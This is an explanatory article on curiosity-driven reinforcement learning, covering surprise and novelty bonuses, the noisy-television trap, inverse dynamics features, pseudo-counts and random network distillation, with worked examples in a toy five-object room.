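# Curiosity-driven agents drawn into noisy, distracting or hazardous states

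## How a curiosity reward works and how it can go wrong

Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning rewards an agent for seeking out what it cannot yet predict, has not yet seen or can still learn. This reward is usually added to the reward for a task, but sometimes replaces it. The methods exist because many tasks give reward so rarely that an agent acting at random never finds any. In well-known failures, a curious agent can stay in front of a source of random noise, spend its time on useless facts, or enter a state that damages it or that it cannot leave.

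### Agents, rewards and discounting

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$, and the agent receives an observation $o_t$, which may show the whole state or only part of it (a game screen shows the current room and not the next one). The agent takes an action $a_t$, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward $r_t$. A policy $\pi$ is the rule that gives the probability of each action in the light of what the agent has observed. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected return:

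$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% of the same reward now; at $\gamma = 0.9$, it is worth almost nothing. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview of the field, illustrates the effect of $\gamma$ with a short corridor that has a goal at one end. With $\gamma = 0$, only a reward one step away has any value. With $\gamma = 1$, all routes that eventually reach the goal are equally good, while a value in between favours the shortest path.

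The extrinsic reward is the reward that the environment or the designer gives for the task. It is sparse when it is zero for almost all states and actions. The usual example, also used in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019), is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent scores points only by finding objects or reaching the exit of a room.

The simplest way to explore is to take a random action some fraction of the time, but this rarely works when rewards are sparse. If a goal is 20 correct moves away and each move has four possible actions, random play reaches it about once in a trillion attempts. The odds are better in real games, but still poor. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a random agent in Montezuma's Revenge finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps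 and leaves that room once every few million. Until the agent receives some reward, it has nothing to learn from. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam and Sastry, 2017) reports that every standard algorithm scored no better than random agents in simulated control tasks where the agent had to work out complex movements before receiving any reward.

### Adding a bonus

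The remedy is a second reward, which the agent computes for itself from its own observations. This is the intrinsic reward, or curiosity bonus. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total as

$$r_t = r_t^{e} + \beta\, r_t^{i}$$

where $r_t^e$ is the extrinsic reward, $r_t^i$ the intrinsic reward and $\beta$ the weight on curiosity. With $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary reinforcement learning. Without the extrinsic term, the agent is purely curious. The sum is still in everyday use: *What You Think is What You See* (2026) trains an agent built on a vision-language model (a neural network that takes in images and text) with the same two terms.

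A curiosity bonus gives the policy a signal to improve on long before the agent earns any task reward, because the agent receives a bonus for each unfamiliar room it enters. As a room becomes familiar, its bonus falls, so the largest remaining bonuses are in rooms further away. Ideally, the agent finds the task reward while exploring them.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal, and the task rewarded it only for reaching the goal. With the task reward alone, it never found the goal. With a curiosity bonus as well, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent in the distillation paper reached a final average of 8,152 points with its bonus, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without one.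 An average human player scores 4,753.

Adding a curiosity bonus changes the problem the agent is solving. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, point out that the policy that maximises the sum of the bonus and the task reward may not maximise the task reward itself. They found that the same bonus helped in Montezuma's Revenge but hurt in the game James Bond, where an agent trained on the score alone did substantially better. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win.

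An extra reward of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Here $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state, $s$ is the state the agent leaves and $s'$ is the one it enters. The agent gains reward by moving to a state with higher $\Phi$ but loses it on returning, so going round in circles earns nothing. Most curiosity bonuses lack this property because they are never negative. They avoid lasting harm to the task only if they fade as the agent learns, or if the designer shrinks their weight $\beta$ over time. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes both the shrinking weight and the problem that some bonuses never fade in noisy environments.

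### Surprise, entropy and two kinds of uncertainty

To see why, take an agent with a forward model, meaning a learned model that predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. Suppose the model gave probability $q(o)$ to the observation $o$ that then occurred. The surprise of that observation is

$$-\log_2 q(o)$$

measured in bits. Something the model held certain has a surprise of 0 bits, something it gave an even chance has 1 bit, and something it gave one chance in 1,024 has 10. When observations are images, a model often produces one predicted image and the agent uses the squared error. As Burda and colleagues explain in the large-scale study, this amounts to surprise under a bell curve of fixed width.

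Entropy is surprise averaged over what can happen, for a forecaster whose probabilities are correct. If the true probabilities are $p(o)$, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -\sum_o p(o)\log_2 p(o)$$

Eight equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 3 bits, and a certain outcome has none. A forecaster with the wrong probabilities suffers more surprise than this on average, and the excess can be written out separately:

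$$\text{average surprise} = H(p) + \sum_o p(o)\log_2\frac{p(o)}{q(o)}$$

The added sum is never negative, and it is zero only when the forecast matches the true probabilities. If it rains on half of all days, with no pattern, and a forecaster announces a 90% chance of rain every morning, her average surprise is about 1.74 bits a day. Of this, 0.74 bits come from her mistaken forecast, and she could eliminate them by keeping good records. The remaining 1 bit is the entropy of the weather, which records can't reduce. Likewise, when a curious agent has a perfect model of a random environment, its expected reward for surprise equals the entropy of what happens next, as Burda and colleagues observe, so the agent will go where entropy is highest.

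The two parts correspond to two kinds of uncertainty. Irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty remains however much data the agent collects. Reducible (epistemic) uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data removes it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the Swahili word "kichwa". A person who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure whether the word means head or tail as whether the coin will land heads or tails, but a dictionary can resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

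Whether uncertainty is reducible, however, depends on which observations are available. Hüllermeier and Waegeman themselves ask what counts as additional information, since two classes of object that overlap too much to tell apart on one measurement may separate cleanly with a second. Young (2026) proves the point in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. In his construction, all the training data come from one place, where the labels are fair coin flips, while a hidden bit fixes the label at another place. No amount of data from the first place gives any information about the hidden bit, but a single observation at the other place reveals it.

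When an agent chooses its own observations, it makes sense to call uncertainty reducible if some course of action open to the agent would remove it. This applies even if that course of action would harm the agent or be irreversible, such as going through a one-way door to find out what is behind it.

### Where prediction errors come from

Noise is only one reason why a forward model goes on making mistakes. The distillation paper of Burda and colleagues lists four sources of prediction error:

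1. Too little data. The model has seen few similar examples.
2. Randomness. The thing to predict is itself random.
3. A model that lacks information or capacity. The observation may leave out something that matters, such as whether a door out of view is locked, or the network may be too small for the pattern.
4. Failed optimisation. A good predictor exists within the model's reach, and training does not find it.

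A curiosity bonus should reward only the prediction error that comes from a lack of data, because visiting a state reduces that error. Error from the other sources can stay high no matter how often the agent visits. This can happen even in a deterministic environment, since a small network cannot predict the output of a pseudo-random number generator. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues also point out that a poor learning algorithm, a weak class of models or a partial view of the state can cause the same trouble as true randomness.

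In practice, the agent receives a single number that combines the different sources of error. A large error in a new place may mean there is much to learn there, or nothing. Hou and colleagues argue that most methods for distinguishing these cases need either strong assumptions about the state space or a great deal of data, and that noise dominates early exploration.

### Three different failures

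The best-known failure is attraction to noise. The usual example is the noisy television, a screen of static whose next picture nobody can predict. Hou and colleagues distinguish a television that is already on from one that the agent switches on with a remote control. The remote makes the problem worse because the agent can then produce noise whenever it presses the button. *CIG* (2026) adds such noise to standard test environments, where the agent fully controls when the picture changes but not what appears. When Burda and colleagues put a television with a channel button into their nine-room maze, learning slowed drastically.

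Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, show that a surprise reward can favour noise over information even when the agent is perfectly trained. Their example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice. It can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves a display switched off, or it can keep the display active and not inspect. The display follows a random rule that the agent already knows, so the agent learns nothing from watching it. Yet for every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, the policies that maximise expected surprise are exactly those that never inspect. These policies are optimal under correct forecasts, so more training would only bring an agent closer to them.

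Attraction to useless but learnable things is less clearly a malfunction. Chen and colleagues draw a small map with the task rewards at the top and a long corridor along the bottom. At the start every location is new and carries the same bonus, so the agent may set off down the corridor, collecting bonuses and leaving the task rewards behind. Exploring the corridor does reduce the agent's uncertainty. But things are useless only relative to some task, and an intrinsic reward contains no information about the task. This kind of bonus runs out once the agent has learned everything, though in a large world that may take more time than the agent has.

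Harmful or irreversible states are a separate problem because of what a visit does to the agent. In their study of purely curious agents, Burda and colleagues removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so that death became just another transition, "to be avoided only if it is boring". Their agents tended to avoid dying because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they already knew well. Video games happen to provide this restart, but a robot that falls down a staircase doesn't get one, and an environment may contain traps, from which no action leads back to the rest of the world.

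These failures need separate names because fixing one may not fix the others. An agent that ignores noise completely may still keep reading useless facts until they run out, and it may still go through the one-way door, since there is something to learn in the room behind it.

### The test world

We can try every kind of bonus on the same cases by imagining a small room with five objects. At each step, the agent picks one object and looks at it or, if it is the trapdoor, goes through it.

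| Object | What the agent sees | What the agent starts with |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | The same bit at every look, on or off | Probability 1/2 for each value |
| Coin | The result of a fresh, fair flip at each look | A uniform prior over the coin's bias: every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally plausible |
| Static screen | A new random image at each look | No way to predict any image from earlier ones |
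| Catalogue | The bit on one of 1,000 numbered pages | Every page has its own fixed, random bit, and no page gives a clue to another |
| Trapdoor | A room the agent has never seen | No knowledge of the room, and no way back from it |

A single look at the lamp removes all uncertainty about it. The coin involves both kinds of uncertainty. The agent can learn the coin's fixed bias to any precision, but each flip remains random even after the agent has learned that the coin is fair. Before the first look, the agent assigns a probability of one half to each outcome for both the lamp and the coin, just as with the Swahili word and the toss.

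The coin and the static screen are both random, but only the coin becomes familiar. The agent soon sees both faces of the coin many times, while the screen has so many possible images that in practice none repeats. This difference matters for any bonus based on novelty, meaning how unfamiliar an observation is. The catalogue contains a thousand small facts and no noise. The agent can learn each fact in one look, but none is relevant to any task. The trapdoor also leads to something the agent could learn, but an agent that goes through it can never look at the lamp, the coin, the screen or the catalogue again.

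## Prediction error as reward and the noisy-television experiments

One way to make an agent curious is to reward it whenever its predictions turn out wrong. Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, proposed this for a system in which a controller chooses the actions and a world model learns to predict what the controller will observe next. The controller receives reward whenever prediction and observation disagree, so ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to bring about situations that the model predicts badly. As the model learns from those situations, its predictions usually improve, the reward shrinks, and the controller gets "bored" and turns to something else that the model still predicts badly.

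Schmidhuber pointed out the flaw himself in a second paper, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991). If part of the environment is random, the model keeps making mistakes there however long it trains, and the controller keeps receiving reward for them. He saw a related problem with regularities that are real but very hard to learn. A learner should start with the easy ones, but a reward for errors gives it no reason to. He proposed rewarding improvement in the model's predictions instead of the errors.

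Schmidhuber's *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) later contrasted an agent that always stays in the dark with one that sits in front of a screen of white noise. The first agent's observations are perfectly predictable and the second's are completely unpredictable, but neither agent has anything to learn. Rewarding correct predictions would therefore lead an agent to stay in the dark, while rewarding prediction errors would lead it to the screen.

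### The bonus as a squared error

The modern form of the bonus, which Burda and colleagues used in their large-scale study, is a squared error:

$$r_t^i = \left\| f(o_t, a_t) - \phi(o_{t+1}) \right\|^2$$

The function $\phi$ turns an observation into a list of numbers, its features. The forward model $f$ predicts the features of the next observation, and the bonus is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual features. This sum equals the surprise of the actual features under a bell curve of fixed width centered on the prediction, up to a scale factor and a constant.

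With a perfect model, the expected surprise of each transition equals its entropy, so an agent that earns surprise as its reward has an expected return of

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t H\big(p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)\big)\right]$$

where $H(p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t))$ is the entropy of what follows action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. In a fully deterministic world every term is zero, and the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. If the world contains a source of randomness, the agent does best by heading for transitions with high entropy and repeating them for as long as it can. More training makes this worse, because it removes the bonus from everything except the noise.

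An agent rewarded for squared error seeks variance instead of entropy. The best single prediction of a random quantity is its average, and the expected squared error that remains is the variance. Variance and entropy usually rise together, but not always. For example, one screen of 200 pixels might turn entirely black or entirely white at random, while on another each pixel turns black or white independently. The first has 1 bit of entropy per picture and the second has 200. The best prediction for both is a uniform mid-grey, which is wrong by 0.5 at every pixel, so both screens give a reward of $200 \times 0.25 = 50$ and the agent would be indifferent between them.

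The same arithmetic gives the bonus for each object in the test world. We assume the agent predicts a number between 0 and 1 for the lamp, the coin and each page of the catalogue, and the static screen has 200 independent black or white pixels.

| Object | Bonus at the first look | Bonus afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 0.25 | 0 |
| Coin | 0.25 | About 0.25 at every look, forever |
| Static screen | 50 | 50 at every look, forever |
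| Catalogue | 0.25 | 0.25 for each unread page, 0 for a page already read |
| Trapdoor | Probably high, because the agent has never seen the room | Depends on what the room contains |

The lamp and the coin give the agent the same bonus the first time it looks at them. After that, the agent knows the lamp's bit, predicts it exactly and gets no further bonus from it. For the coin, the agent can do no better than predict 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 whichever way the coin falls, so the bonus continues indefinitely. The agent can learn the coin's bias, but this hardly affects the bonus. While its estimate of the bias is still off, the bonus is on average at most about 0.03 higher than its permanent level.

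The whole catalogue yields a total bonus of 250, which the static screen yields in five looks. Without the screen, the coin would yield as much as the catalogue for the first thousand looks, and would keep yielding a bonus after the catalogue's ran out. The bonus contains no penalty for going through the trapdoor and being unable to return. An agent that expected a quiet room on the other side would stay out, but only because it would lose the screen. If it expected a noisier screen there, it would go through.

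An experiment in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a similar source of noise. The environment is a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The left half is learnable, but in the right half the agent sees 200 new random bits each time it visits a cell. The experiment measures error as the square root of the total squared error, which is about 7.07 (the square root of 50) for a model that guesses 0.5 for every bit. Over five runs, agents with Schmidhuber's original reward ended with an average error of 7.11, practically the same as guessing.

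### Choosing what to predict

The simplest choice of features is the raw pixels, with $\phi(o) = o$. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, illustrate the problem with this choice using an agent that watches leaves move in a breeze. The breeze is hard to predict, and the position of every leaf is harder, so the prediction error stays high and the agent stays curious about leaves that do not affect it.

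The alternative is to predict a summary of the image that leaves out such details. Burda and colleagues say a good summary should be stable, so that the features of a given image don't change during training; compact, with few numbers and little irrelevant detail; and sufficient, meaning that it keeps everything important. None of the four kinds of features they compared clearly has all three properties.

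| Features | How the agent obtains them | Stable | Compact | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Uses the image as it is | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random features | Passes the image through a neural network whose random weights never change | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| Variational autoencoder features | Trains one network to compress the image into a short code and another to rebuild the image from it | No | Yes | Yes |
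| Inverse dynamics features | Trains a network to work out which action the agent took between two observations | No | Yes | Maybe |

An autoencoder's code may still contain noise, because the code has to be good enough to rebuild the picture, noise included. Inverse dynamics features, which Pathak and colleagues introduced, deal with noise more directly. The agent encodes two successive observations separately, and a network $g$ guesses the action that came between them:

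$$\hat{a}_t = g\big(\phi(o_t), \phi(o_{t+1})\big)$$

Training adjusts $\phi$ and $g$ together to improve the guesses. The forward model then predicts $\phi(o_{t+1})$ from $\phi(o_t)$ and the action, and its error becomes the bonus. The direction the leaves blew doesn't help determine which way the agent turned, so training doesn't push $\phi$ to encode the leaves. If $\phi$ omits them, the forward model never has to predict them, and the agent earns no bonus for watching them.

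Pathak and colleagues divide what an agent sees into things it controls, things it doesn't control but that can affect it (such as a car with another driver), and everything else. Ideally the features would keep the first two and drop the rest. It's less clear that training keeps the other car, since its position may not help much in predicting which way the agent steered. Burda and colleagues rate the features only "maybe" sufficient because the features may leave out important parts of the environment that the agent can't immediately affect.

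Pathak and colleagues tested robustness to noise in a nine-room maze built in the video game Doom, where the agent earned a reward only for finding a vest about 270 steps away. They replaced 40% of every image with white noise. The agent with inverse dynamics features still achieved a perfect score. The agent that predicted pixels did much worse, although it had learned the same task without the noise.

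The result shows that these features can filter out noise, but the test is less demanding than it looks because the noise filled the same part of the image wherever the agent went. Noise of this kind can obscure the useful part of the bonus, but it can't draw the agent toward any particular place, since no action brings more of it.

Inverse dynamics features fail when the agent's own action causes the noise. Suppose the agent has a button that switches a television to a random channel. To infer from two frames whether the agent pressed it, the network has to detect that the picture changed. Because $\phi$ encodes each frame separately, the network can do this only if the features contain some information about which picture was on the screen. Training therefore keeps this information, although it removed the leaves. Each press then makes part of the next frame's features random. The forward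 model can't predict that part, so the agent earns a bonus for every press.

### Curious agents in 54 environments

Before trying the television, Burda and colleagues tested purely curious agents in 54 ordinary environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks, a version of Pong in which curious agents control both paddles, and two versions of a maze. In the games and robot tasks, the agents learned from the curiosity bonus alone. They received no signal that a game had ended, and the researchers used the score only to measure the outcome.

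Agents that predicted pixels did badly everywhere. Autoencoder features worked fairly well but made training unstable, so the full Atari comparison used only inverse dynamics features and random features. The agent scored higher than a random agent in 75% of the games with inverse dynamics features and in 70% with random features. (A caption in the same paper gives about 71% and 67% for most of training.) Inverse dynamics features beat random features in only 55% of the games, even though random features are not learned. Burda and colleagues suggest that a forward model learns more easily when its targets never change.

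Some of the agents did much better than a random agent, which is easy to beat. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the remaining bricks form more complicated patterns as the game goes on. The agent keeps playing to see them and scores points along the way. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

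Burda and colleagues name Atlantis and Ice Hockey as games where curiosity failed, and they found environments where the agent seemed to minimise the score. This can happen because the score has little to do with exploring, or because the agent explores badly. In Pong, the agent kept the ball in play instead of trying to win the point. When both players were driven by curiosity, the rallies grew so long that the Atari emulator broke down, cycling through random background colours and no longer responding to the agent.

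A curious agent can also score well for the wrong reason. OpenAI's blog post *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* reports that one such agent played Bowling better than agents trained directly on a simplified version of the score. OpenAI's explanation is that the scoreboard flashes in a hard-to-predict way after a strike, so seeking out the flashes led the agent to bowl well.

Burda and colleagues suspect that curiosity succeeded overall because game designers place new things to see along the path to winning. If so, the 75% may reflect the design of Atari games as much as the力 of curiosity, and it would be risky to expect the same result in an environment that nobody designed for a player. Adding a curiosity bonus with a weight of 0.01 to the game reward improved the average score in four of five Atari games with sparse rewards, but the researchers saw no large difference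 overall and had not tuned the weight.

A source of noise can keep the bonus high, but the bonus can also run out too early, and the agent may then stop exploring. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. with curiosity alone and then moved it to the third. Without further training, it covered an average distance of 319. After more curiosity training on the third level, it covered only 97. Their explanation is that the agent couldn't get past a difficult point and could already predict everything before it, so it received almost no bonus and its policy gradually got worse.

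### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues didn't see agents get caught by noise in their games, so they built an environment to demonstrate the problem. They reused their nine-room maze, which had a single reward at the goal. At each step, the agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees to either side or stand still. They added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel, then compared agents using inverse dynamics features with agents using random features, both with and without the television.

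Inverse dynamics features had handled the white noise in the Doom maze perfectly, but the agent could not control that noise. When the agent had a remote control for the television, the television slowed learning drastically even with these features.

But Burda and colleagues add that, if the experiment runs for long enough, the agents "do sometimes converge" to reaching the goal consistently. The researchers don't say how often. Popular accounts tend to omit this detail. The news site Quartz wrote that a curious agent would get "drawn into watching the TV forever" and that the agent in the experiment found the television irresistible. The same article, however, reports Harri Edwards, one of the researchers, as saying that agents could sometimes leave the television when their surroundings seemed more interesting than the next channel. OpenAI wrote only that the agent "sometimes gets trapped".

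This is consistent with the entropy argument, which describes an agent with a perfect model, an optimal policy and no reward except surprise. The agents in the maze met none of these conditions. Their forward models still made mistakes about rooms they had rarely seen, so for a while those rooms could yield a bonus comparable to the television's. They also earned a reward for reaching the goal, so an agent that happened to reach it a few times had a reason to go back. Whether an agent escapes the television presumably depends on the size of the task reward relative to the television's bonus, but the experiment didn't vary this ratio.

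### Natural traps and hidden causes

A game can contain noise that researchers didn't add. In *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) found a trap in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through four mazes, robbing banks and avoiding the police. Whenever the car leaves a maze through the side of the screen, the banks reappear in new places.

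Mavor-Parker and colleagues noticed the trap in videos of an agent with inverse dynamics features. The agent repeatedly drove in and out of the maze, dropping dynamite. It couldn't predict where the banks would reappear or when the dynamite would explode, and its own actions caused both events, so this is a natural case of action-triggered noise. When the researchers trained such agents themselves and measured how much of the maze the car covered, the agents explored at first, then fell into the trap. Most of the other curiosity methods they tried were relatively unaffected, though those agents didn't explore especially well either. A version of the agent that subtracted estimated noise from its bonus avoided the trap.

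An earlier version of the paper, *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (2021), reports that the trapped agents scored well. Banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, which earned points, so the score rose as the agents' coverage of the maze fell sharply. Anyone judging exploration by score would have counted this as a success. The large-scale study evaluated its Atari agents mainly by score, so it could have missed traps of this kind.

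The banks' new positions may not be random. Atari games are deterministic programs, so the positions presumably depend on something in the game's memory that doesn't appear on the screen. The agent can't predict them without observing that cause, so it keeps receiving the bonus. Burda and colleagues gave their forward models the last four frames instead of one to reduce this problem, but extra frames don't help when the missing information is never displayed.

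A weak model has the same effect even when the agent can see everything it needs. In the Doom maze, predicting pixels worked about as well as predicting inverse dynamics features when the agent began every episode in the same room. When it began in any of 17 places, with different textures on the walls, predicting pixels worked less well than predicting the features. Pathak and colleagues think this is probably because a model of the pixels becomes harder to learn as the number of textures grows. The textures were not random, so a better model could have learned them. Mavor-Parker and colleagues imagine a curious warehouse robot that gets distracted by watching another robot whose goal it doesn't understand. The second robot may be following a simple plan, but the first can't predict its movements.

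Atari experiments often use "sticky actions", which can add noise unintentionally. The game occasionally repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so that the agent can't succeed by memorising a fixed sequence of moves. Mavor-Parker and colleagues argue that an agent can't trap itself with this noise, because its actions don't affect the chance of a repeat. But the effect of a repeat depends on where the agent is. In the middle of a room, it may shift the character by a few pixels, while at a doorway it can determine whether the next frame shows the same room or a different one. OpenAI noticed this in Montezuma's Revenge, where sticky actions made the passage between rooms unpredictable. A doorway can therefore be a source of unpredictable frames, like a noisy television, even though the agent can't control when its actions repeat.

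### How later tests add noise

Later researchers wanted tests that took less computation than a 3D maze and could show more precisely where a bonus goes wrong. In the simplest test, which has no agent, Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained a network on pairs of handwritten digits. If the first image was a 0, the second was the same image again. If it was a 1, the second was a random digit from 2 to 9. Once the network has learned all it can, a good curiosity bonus should be the same for both kinds of pair. But the squared error stayed much higher for the random pairs. Leaving out the agent separates this flaw in the bonus from other problems that can arise when an agent learns to act.

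Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested agents in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with rooms and doors. They changed the "done" action, which normally has no use there, so that its only effect was to replace about half of the next observation with random numbers. An agent could therefore use a step to see noise at any time, anywhere in the world. They counted how many different states each agent visited in worlds with four and six rooms. Without the noise, an agent with a bonus for squared prediction error visited more states than an agent with no bonus. The number of states it visited fell dramatically when the noise was available.

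Their version for video games adds a new action to Space Invaders and Super Mario Bros. When the agent chooses it, the next frame shows a random photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, tiled to fill the screen. Meanwhile, the game continues with a fixed, arbitrarily chosen action. The agents trained on curiosity alone. Inverse dynamics features did better than pixels in the normal games, but both failed when the noise action was available.

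A network could in principle avoid this failure by solving the inverse problem without encoding the photograph in any detail. A photograph appears only after the noise action, so one feature that distinguishes photographs from game frames would be enough to identify the action, and the forward model could predict that feature perfectly. But the training only requires the features to contain enough information to guess the action, not to discard the rest. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also tried frames in which every pixel had a random brightness, and the noise again trapped the agents that used the usual bonuses.

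In these tests the agent sets off the noise with a single action. Other tests tie the noise to a place, as in the half-random grid of *Curiosity-Critic*. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) adds a number to the agent's state. The number varies at random in one room of a grid and stays at zero in the others. The agent can't influence the number, but it can choose whether to be in that room.

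The noisy room was a fairly mild trap. The experiment compared an agent trained to reach a particular goal with one that earned a bonus for novelty. The novelty-seeking agent spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room, but its success rate fell by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent.

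## Novelty as reward

A fair coin remains surprising at every flip, but neither of its faces is new after the first few. A robot with a floor plan may enter a room for the first time and find exactly what it predicted, so the room is novel but not surprising. A bonus for prediction error would send the robot to the coin instead of the room, and a bonus for novelty would reverse that choice. *Novelty is not surprise* (2021), an experiment on how people explore, makes the same distinction, with a novelty seeker preferring rarely visited states even when it is sure which actions lead to them.

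### Counting visits

The simplest measure of novelty is a count. If $N(s)$ is the number of times the agent has visited state $s$, the usual bonus is

$$r_t^i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s_t)}}$$

The square root comes from statistics. The uncertainty of an average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so an agent needs four times as many visits to halve it. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) explain in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that this form of bonus comes with a guarantee in worlds small enough for an agent to list every state. If the agent keeps a count for each pair of state and action, there is a finite limit on how far it can fall short of the best policy. They also cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that bonuses shrinking as fast as $1/N$ can't give such a guarantee, because the agent explores too little.

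To apply the count to the test world, we assume that each distinct picture is a separate state, the count includes the current observation, and the agent can see the catalogue's page numbers.

| Object | Bonus at the first look | Bonus at the 100th look |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 1 | 0.1 |
| Coin | 1 | About 0.14, since each face has come up about 50 times |
| Static screen | 1 | 1 |
| Catalogue | 1 | 1 for an unread page |
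| Trapdoor | 1 | Depends on what the room contains |

With a count-based bonus, the coin behaves much like the lamp, as a designer would want. The count handles the lamp slightly worse than prediction error does, because it keeps rewarding the agent for looking when there is nothing left to learn, whereas the prediction-error bonus dropped to zero after one look. The static screen has about $10^{60}$ possible pictures, so its bonus never falls. The trapdoor earns the same bonus as any other new thing, since a count contains no information about whether the agent can come back.

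If the agent counted how often it had looked at the screen, rather than how often it had seen each picture, the bonus would fade as it does for the lamp. But an agent that receives only raw images has no label identifying the different pictures as coming from one screen.

### Counts for states that never repeat

Exact counts are of little use in a video game, where almost every frame differs from all earlier ones in some pixel, so nearly all counts are zero and every frame looks equally new. Bellemare and colleagues solved this with a density model, which assigns each observation a probability based on everything the agent has seen so far. Unlike a forward model, it does not use the order of events.

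Let $\rho$ be the probability that the model assigns to an observation, and $\rho'$ the probability it would assign after training on that observation once more. If the model were simply counting, $\rho$ would be the count divided by the total, and one more sighting would add 1 to both:

$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}$$

Solving these two equations gives the pseudo-count:

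$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

If one more sighting of an observation raises its probability under the model from 2% to 3%, the pseudo-count is 1.94, so the observation counts as seen about twice. If the probability rises only to 2.01%, the pseudo-count is about 196. For this to work, training on an observation must never lower its probability. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which replaced the simple density model of Bellemare and colleagues with a neural network, notes that the model must also learn more slowly as its data accumulate.

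Bellemare and colleagues tested the idea in Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and grew with the number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a pseudo-count bonus learned to travel through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level within 50 million frames. Most earlier agents had scored close to zero.

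With pseudo-counts, the novelty bonus can also fade at the static screen, depending on how the density model generalises from one picture to the next. Suppose the model treats the 200 pixels as independent and has seen $n$ pictures from the screen. One more picture raises the probability of each of its pixel values by a factor of about $1 + 1/n$, and of the whole picture by about $(1+1/n)^{200}$. For large $n$, the formula then gives a pseudo-count of roughly $n/200$. After 20,000 looks the pseudo-count is about 100 and the bonus has fallen to 0.1, although no picture has ever repeated, because the model has in effect learned what static looks like. This is still ten times the coin's bonus after the same number of looks. With a model that memorised whole pictures, the bonus would never fall this low.

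### Random network distillation

Density models of images are slow to run on the thousands of parallel games used in modern training. In "Exploration by Random Network Distillation", Burda and colleagues proposed a measure of familiarity that needs less computation. It relies on the fact that a neural network makes smaller errors on inputs similar to those it was trained on.

1. The researchers create a network $f$, the target, with random weights and never train it. It turns any observation into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular.
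2. A second network $\hat f$, the predictor, receives the same observation and tries to produce the same numbers.
3. The agent's bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs:

$$r_t^i = \left\|\hat f(o_{t+1}) - f(o_{t+1})\right\|^2$$

4. Training adjusts the predictor to reduce this difference on the observations the agent has collected.

The predictor copies the target well on familiar observations and badly on new ones. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of examples of one other digit. The predictor's error on unseen images of that digit fell as the number of training examples of it increased.

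Unlike a forward model, the predictor in distillation receives the observation it has to process. When a coin is flipped, a forward model has to predict the result before the coin lands. The distillation predictor sees the result, and the target's output for "heads" is the same every time. Chance determines only which face the agent sees, so after enough flips the predictor has learned the target's output for both faces and the bonus is close to zero. Distillation also avoids errors from a model that is too weak, because the designer can give the predictor the same structure as the target, which makes a perfect copy possible.

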